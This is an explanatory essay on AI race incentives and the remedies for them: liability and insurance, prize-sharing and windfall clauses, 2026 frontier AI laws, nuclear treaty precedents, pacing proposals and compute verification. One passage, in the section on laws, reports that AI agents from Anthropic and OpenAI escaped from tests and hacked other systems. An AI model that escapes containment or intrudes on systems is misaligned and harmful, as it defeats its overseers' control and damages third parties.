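Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how a "race to the top" works in hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people do so. He also believes customers and the media can have a similar effect.

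Some safety practices have spread. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Anthropic says it encouraged the other two, which fits the order of events, but concern from governments and the public may have influenced all three. Some developers have also adopted biological weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. These filters are better evidence that safety practices have spread than published promises are, because they can block dangerous requests.

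There is less evidence about customers. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. But publicity alone could explain that rise, and the dispute was about military uses of AI, not protection against a catastrophic accident. Although customers can see whether a company stands up to the government, they have no good way of judging whether its next model has a 0.1 or a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. As in banking, they may reward the company that hides the larger risk.

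Competing to set the best example can also speed up the race. Amodei acknowledges that being in the lead gives a company more influence and accelerates the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that even its own standards are far too low. If Anthropic's example cut the risk from each new model by a fifth but also led the industry to build a third more models at that reduced level of risk, the total risk would be about 7 percent higher.

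## Can liability, shared prizes or legal limits remove the incentive?

A government can change what a company gains from taking a risk, even without an agreement among rivals. It can make the company pay for any harm it causes, take away part of the prize, or forbid the risky action.

### Making the risk-taker pay

In the running example, a rival gains 1 unit from a step with a 0.5 percent chance of causing 10,000 units of harm to the world. It takes the step because its own loss would be only 100. If a court could make it pay for all the harm, its expected payment would be 50 and it would not take the step. The highest risk it would accept would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

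But a company can't pay more than it has. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyzes people and firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A company worth 100 faces an expected payment of 0.5, not 50, so it still takes the step. If the disaster would have destroyed the company anyway, liability doesn't change its incentive, because it has nothing more to lose.

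Judgment-proof companies also have too little reason to be careful. A safeguard that cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 percent would save the world 10 units on average, but it would save the company only 0.1.

Compulsory insurance can correct much of this. If the company has to buy 5,000 units of cover before each step, the premium at fair odds is 25, far more than the step is worth. The company will now accept a risk of at most 0.02 percent. The safeguard also becomes worthwhile, because it cuts the premium by 5.

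This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, the premium stays at 25 whatever the company does. After paying it, the company has only 75 left to lose, so if it still goes ahead, the safeguard is worth just 0.075 to it, less than without insurance. Shavell finds that it may then be better to require companies to own a minimum amount of assets, though this shuts out small companies whose work would have been worth the risk.

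### How much can insurers cover?

Insurers also have limited assets. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. That coverage would pay for about an eighth of 1 percent of a disaster that size, and nobody can insure against extinction.

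Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the race for market share is a bigger problem than a lack of assets. Alphabet and Microsoft could pay $20 billion, and Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep that much in cash. Customers reward a developer for fixing everyday errors, but rarely for preventing a catastrophe that probably won't happen. An insurer would care about the catastrophe because it would have to pay for it.

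But insurers can also race one another, and one that charges too little for covering a rare disaster can look successful for years, as AIG did before 2008. Trout therefore favors a single specialized insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual, owned by its policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a mutual, modeled on one that insures American nuclear plants. Its members would have good reason to police one another, but only for losses up to the coverage limit.

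In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil suggest catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, a separate legal entity holds it, and the developer pays the investors a regular fee. If a catastrophe of a defined kind occurs, the money is already there, which it wasn't at AIG. Reti and Weil add that regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's license.

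Friedman would make rivals pay any damages that the company at fault can't. If there were ten companies worth 100 each, victims of a 10,000-unit disaster could recover 1,000 instead of 100. The company taking the risk would still expect to pay only 0.5, so the scheme relies on the other nine to restrain it through shared safety tools, audits or agreements.

Sharing a company's bills among its rivals could make it more reckless. Friedman answers that the company would have to use up its own money first, and that any remaining recklessness would give its rivals more reason to watch it. A harder problem is that the scheme turns an external loss into a shared one. If every company expects to lose 100 no matter who causes the disaster, holding back protects none of them, which is why the players in Tan's model keep racing.

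American nuclear law includes a version of this idea. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, all reactor operators contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. But the act also caps total liability at the insurance available to the industry, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap doesn't limit the harm itself.

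Victims may also struggle to prove that a developer was careless. Strict liability would make the developer pay without such proof. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that this could hurt the people it is meant to protect if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth to them. The European Union abandoned a proposed AI liability law in early 2025. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG and two other large insurers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from standard policies.

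### How large would the liability have to be?

Tan calculates the liability that would stop players from deploying AGI too early. In the earlier example, deploying costs 10, there is an 80 percent chance that the AGI is safe, and a disaster costs each of the two players 500. They deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, although their combined losses make deployment worthwhile only above 262.5. If a player who deploys an unsafe AGI has to pay an additional *L*, players deploy once the prize exceeds

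(10 + 0.2*L*)/0.8,

which reaches 262.5 when *L* is 1,000, or twice what one player loses.

A liability of 500 isn't enough. A player's own share of the damage cancels out of its decision, so the liability has to cover the whole harm. Tan counts only the two players' losses. If a disaster also hurt everyone else, the liability would have to cover their losses too.

Smaller amounts still help. With a prize of 100, a liability of 350 is enough to stop both players.

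Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and that no court would survive to collect it. But he argues that liability can still deter developers before they launch. They would deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they launched without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Tan reasons that a developer can't dismiss the liability by assuming nobody would be left to enforce it, because it can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

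That reasoning is sound for the certificate rule but weaker for Tan's formula, in which the developer pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. A developer who thinks half of all failures would kill everyone will count only half the liability. Taking the deposit in advance doesn't change this, because forfeiting it makes no difference to a developer who is dead.

Forfeiting the deposit at launch avoids the problem and requires less money, because a guaranteed loss of 200 deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000. But a developer with a certificate then risks nothing, so safety depends entirely on whoever issues the certificates. Tan also acknowledges that a player who expects AGI to bring total dominance may be willing to lose the deposit.

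### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. The table shows how this changes the point at which players deploy in the same example.

| Loser's share of the prize | Players deploy once the prize exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 |
| 47.6% | 262.5 |

Giving the loser a small share of the prize does little. The loser has to get almost half before the players wait as long as they should. Combining sharing with liability reduces how much of each is needed. With a liability of 200, a share of 38 percent is enough.

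A "windfall clause", proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, is a promise to give much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes, rather than to the losing teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and each team considers giving it away *d* times as bad as a disaster, the promise effectively multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

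In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 60 percent. If *d* is 0.2 and the teams promise 65 percent of the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.70.

Both would therefore want to sign. Bova and colleagues find that teams are generally more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. A team whose lead is so large that it is already completely safe has no reason to join.

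The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout can block it. A government could avoid this problem by taxing windfall profits instead, but it couldn't tax companies outside its tax jurisdiction.

It is also doubtful that the winner would keep the promise. Bova and colleagues show that teams rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead. The temptation to withdraw is stronger after the race, when the danger has passed. In the example, giving the money away at that point would cost the winner 0.13 and gain it nothing. A company with transformative AI might also be powerful enough to ignore a court. If rivals expect the winner to break its promise, they will race as if there were no clause.

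Sharing the prize can discourage useful effort as well as reckless effort. If the prize is 100, a research project that raises a company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth 10 to it. If the loser gets 40 percent of the prize, winning is worth only 20 more than losing, so the same project is worth 2. Some of the research lost would only have canceled out a rival's, but some might have produced a better medicine or a safer system. Neither model includes effort, so neither can be used to estimate how much of each kind would be lost. A windfall clause should do less damage than equal sharing because it leaves ordinary profits alone. Neither approach can divide a military advantage the way it divides money.

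### What the law requires

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models.

| Law | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
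| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation. California's limit is also $1 million per violation. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, or roughly $1 million every ten minutes. If skipping a test brought a release forward and earned an extra $500 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't remove the incentive even if it were certain.

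The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, The Next Web reported in August. For OpenAI the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, enough to deter the same shortcut if the chance of being fined were above one in three. That is still small compared with the possible harm, since a 0.1 percent chance of a $16 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $16 billion. The EU can also restrict a model's access to its market, which may be a stronger threat.

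The state laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. They don't set a minimum level of safety for models. California's law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, since a developer there may weaken its safety rules as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. None of the four laws requires developers to get a license before releasing a model.

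Laws that apply to products may also miss dangers that arise earlier. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. Kierans and colleagues argue that oversight has to start during development, because a model can escape or be stolen before anyone sells it.

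An audit's reliability depends on the auditor. If each of five auditors has an independent 20 percent chance of passing an unsafe model, a developer that can try them all has a 67 percent chance of finding one that will pass it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, criticizes proposals to let developers choose among private inspectors and would instead require liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also has money at stake.

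### At least as safe as before

A law that did set a level of safety could use a fixed limit or compare each new system with existing ones. The European transport principle that Williams and colleagues mention takes the second approach. French railway engineers call it *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Under this principle, a new train can be worse in one respect if it makes up for it in others.

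Requiring each new system to be at least as safe as the last preserves safety improvements, while a fixed limit allows later systems to become less safe. But errors can build up when each system is compared only with the last. Suppose regulators can't detect a 10 percent increase in risk. Ten generations of systems that each seem as safe as the last could raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.26 percent. Under a fixed limit of 0.1 percent, the same error would allow a risk of at most 0.11 percent. A regulator could use both rules together.

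Unlike railways, which have long accident records to compare, AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Both rules also apply to each system separately, so doubling the number of equally safe systems could double the total risk.

Courts sometimes refuse to judge a company by what its competitors do. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one either, but the court found the owner negligent because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer that skips a test and argues that its rivals skip it too could lose for the same reason.

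### When regulators don't know how bold a company is

To set the right tax on risky steps, a regulator has to know how much a company would lose in a disaster. Suppose the world gains 1 from the next step if the technology is safe and loses 20 if it is dangerous. The step is worth taking only if the chance of danger is below 4.8 percent. A company that gains 1 and loses only 2 would take the step at any chance of danger up to 33 percent. A tax of 0.86 per step would lower its limit to the right level. Under the same tax, a company that would lose only 1 would continue up to 7.1 percent, while one that would lose 10 would stop at 1.3 percent and give up steps worth taking.

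In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a company that learns about its technology in private. They find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a fixed entry fee and a hard limit on development, with no tax on each step. Below the limit, the company can stop if it gets bad news. Because it is more willing to take risks than the public, any news that makes it stop would make the public want to stop too. A tax without a limit can fail very badly, because each step without a disaster may make the company just optimistic enough to pay the tax on another.

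A later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), recommends a limit on how fast the technology may advance, which the regulator tightens or loosens as it learns more. This rule gives the best worst-case result, whatever risks the company is willing to take and whatever it privately knows. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway.

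*Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for regulators who are unsure of both the costs and the benefits of reducing a harm. It favors limits even when each unit of reduction is equally valuable, a case where economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 analysis favored charges.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company with no rivals. A company in a race may get bad news about the safety of its technology and continue up to the limit anyway, because stopping would give its competitor the lead. The limit would still hold, but the regulator could no longer rely on the company to stop before reaching it. A limit based on public information will also sometimes hold back a company that has correctly learned that its technology is safe.

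### Capture and flight

The largest developers know the most about the technology, so they may persuade the regulators who set these limits to require safeguards those developers already have, or to let them check their own work, as Boeing did. Fixed costs also favor large developers. A $5 million audit is 0.01 percent of OpenAI's yearly revenue but 5 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year. New York spares small companies this burden by covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but this leaves out any smaller developer that builds something dangerous.

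Strict rules may also drive developers to other countries, but moving doesn't help them much if the rules apply wherever they sell. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gives an example from shipping in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil ports. When ships carrying Iranian oil couldn't get this insurance, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

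A tanker has to dock somewhere, but people can download an AI model without going through any port once its developer has published the weights abroad. A company or government that builds a system for its own use may never need access to a foreign market.

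## Can rivals agree to hold back, and check that they do?

No single government's laws reach every rival in a global race, so some rivals will hold back only if they agree to. Their agreement has to set a limit, let each side see that the others are keeping to it, and ensure that no side gains by breaking it. How hard that is depends on what each side stands to gain from holding back or racing ahead, given what the others do.

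### "We stop if you stop"

Suppose two companies each promise to stop if the other does. With the payoffs used earlier for the coordination game, a company whose rival has stopped gets 0 by stopping too and −2 by continuing, so it has no reason to break its promise. Stopping is the better choice even if the company sees only a little more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will stop.

In the prisoner's dilemma, pressing on is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust is enough and the agreement needs a penalty. If a cheater loses 1.5 when caught, the chance of getting caught has to be above two-thirds for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

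Rivals can threaten to start racing again if no court can penalize cheating. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each holds back until the other cheats, then races forever. A cheater gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round after each one is below 50%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a similar threat can work between two firms that see each other's progress. Unless the danger alone is enough to slow a firm down, the firms can keep to a safe pace permanently if and only if each expects to earn more that way than by racing forever.

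The threat of retaliation weakens as the race nears its end, because a company that expects one more step to give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear what its rivals will do afterward.

Conditional promises can also lead to deadlock. If two companies each promise to stop only after the other does, both can keep their word without ever stopping. Treaties often deal with this by naming the countries that must join before the treaty takes effect, but then any of those countries can block it. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 particular countries ratify it, and in 2025 it still lacked ratification from nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia.

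### Four nuclear agreements

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in November 1958 without a treaty or inspections. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviets did, and there were more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year.

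In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but seismometers couldn't reliably tell small explosions from earthquakes. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three. The treaty therefore covered only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, with satellites and with aircraft that collected radioactive dust.

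The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Fallout declined, which removed much of the harm to bystanders. But the treaty did not slow the arms race. The two countries moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not join, and they kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

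In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere. But satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries put more warheads on each missile, which gave each more reason to fear a first strike. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

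The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to 200 interceptors and later to 100. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar in a place the treaty didn't allow. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years before admitting it and agreeing to tear the radar down. Satellites could reveal cheating but couldn't stop it. The United States legally left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

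The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by reversing a step both sides had already taken. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, including the SS-20s and Pershing IIs that had cut warning times in Europe. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and continuously monitored a missile plant in each country until 2001. The treaty didn't cover missiles on ships and aircraft, or any Chinese missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew, citing China's missiles as well.

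### The pause in genetic engineering

Scientists have also held back without a treaty. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

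Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but as far as anyone knows, researchers respected it. Few laboratories could do the work, there was little money in it yet, and the pause lasted only months. In 1977, after rules had replaced the pause, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the government hadn't yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

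### What AI developers proposed in 2026

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said they would favor a pause if everyone else paused. If they meant it, their companies are in a coordination game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because any lab that slows alone risks defeat, but slowing alone carries that risk in both games. A company planning to cheat would also say it favored a joint pause, so such statements are weak evidence.

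On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance ..." for pacing automated AI development, and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

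A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers that day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 by August 2. Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Figures quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signers at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

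In September, the state legislators who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to go beyond those laws by immediately negotiating a pacing agreement and letting independent parties check compliance (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

That month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

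- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For the third step, Amodei thought a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on. He expected joint testing before release to be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself to be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles. But the SALT experience suggests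 that rivals who accept a cap on one thing may build more of another.

In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. If each generation of models has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast the research goes. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, so it would restrain only an extremely fast race.

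Developers could instead pause in response to evidence. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and the others pause related work until they understand the danger. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such a scheme gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, as Anthropic's old promise to pause did.

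### How would anyone check?

| What inspectors would check | Possible method | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Satellite images and electricity use | Usable now |
| Where chips are | Sales records and signals from the chips | Partly available, but smuggled chips are hard to trace |
| What chips are computing | Logs kept by the chips, with spot checks | Mostly research proposals |
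| How a company uses its own models | Evaluators inside the company | Just starting |

Electrical capacity is the easiest thing to count. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. A gigawatt data center would be hard to hide from inspectors, but the amount of computing a gigawatt supports isn't fixed. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, the same power supports more than five times as much computing after five years. Better training methods would let developers do more with that computing. A gigawatt cap could therefore have the same weakness as the cap on missile launchers, which didn't stop each launcher from carrying more warheads.

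Checking what the chips are doing would give a tighter limit. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, and that inspectors compare some of these with the developer's account. If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million chips for a banned project, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. But they could sample only chips they knew about. Logs designed to reveal large training runs may also miss AI agents doing research, since that can look like ordinary use of a model.

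Evaluators inside a company could see what its models are working on. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who could, without revealing its trade secrets, tell rivals whether it is keeping to a limit. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but it is only partly encouraging, because American regulators had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Evaluators who find a problem also need someone with the power to act on it.

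### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no major government has agreed to slow AI development jointly with others.

The United States has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In August the government met with developers and produced a framework for government review of new models, but it hasn't published the rules (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. The government can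 also force a company to hold a model back. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither statement commits China to slowing down. In September, China and the United States took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side interpret an accident but doesn't limit what either builds.

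Britain wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called a week earlier for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

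On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The alerts might still help companies learn from one another's near misses, as airlines do.

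### Cheating and outsiders

Some states cheat on a large scale. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. AI research may be nearly as easy to hide, because a new training method can fit in a few pages of code.

Paul Nitze, an American negotiator on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, argued that verification only has to reveal violations large enough to matter, and early enough for the other side to respond. A cheater with 1 percent of a rival's computing power probably wouldn't make much progress. But the faster AI advances, the less time there is to respond, so a month-long violation that would have been harmless in 2023 might not be now.

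Rivals outside an agreement limit how much its members can slow down. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" the economist Christian Catalini asked, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. If members have a six-month lead and cut their speed by half, an outsider that keeps its pace catches up in a year. Members will have gained six months for safety work, which may be valuable, but they will fall behind if they stay at half speed.

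China may also refuse to freeze the race while it is behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept permanent second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports while seeking cooperation. This would preserve the American lead that gives the companies time to be careful, but it would also give China a reason to distrust American offers to cooperate. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that such a coalition isn't enough and proposes a UN process on verification.

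### Antitrust law and incumbents

Antitrust law forbids many agreements among competitors, and an agreement to release fewer products, or to release them more slowly, looks much like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of prosecution can deter companies from working together on safety even if their plans are legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument close to this literature's claim that competition increases risk-taking. A society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, claiming that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that such a ban can't rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful.

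Altman says OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators. An agreement among companies to limit their pace carries more antitrust risk, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support. Felstead suggests legislation or official guidance to protect safety cooperation. American law also generally allows companies to jointly ask the government to impose a limit.

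Critics suspect that the largest developers want rules that protect their profits. An agreement that froze every company's position would do that at customers' expense, but a limit on only the most advanced models would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. The terms of an agreement therefore matter more than whether the companies proposing it stand to gain.

### The cost of waiting, and what happens afterward

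About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by six months would lead to 3 million more deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay has to lower the risk by more than 30 points. People who disagree about slowing down may therefore disagree mainly about how bad the worst outcome is, or about whether the extra time would make it less likely.

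Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how AI goes wrong. He thinks researchers would have had little to study in 2023.

A pause can also increase the danger once it ends, as it did before the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961. If developers stop training for a year while the supply of chips doubles, the first model afterward could use twice as much computing power as the one they postponed. The larger increase would make the model's risks harder to predict, and each developer would want to train such a model first. A limit on computing power that rises gradually would avoid some of this, if the rivals agree on how it will rise before any of them wants to leave the agreement.
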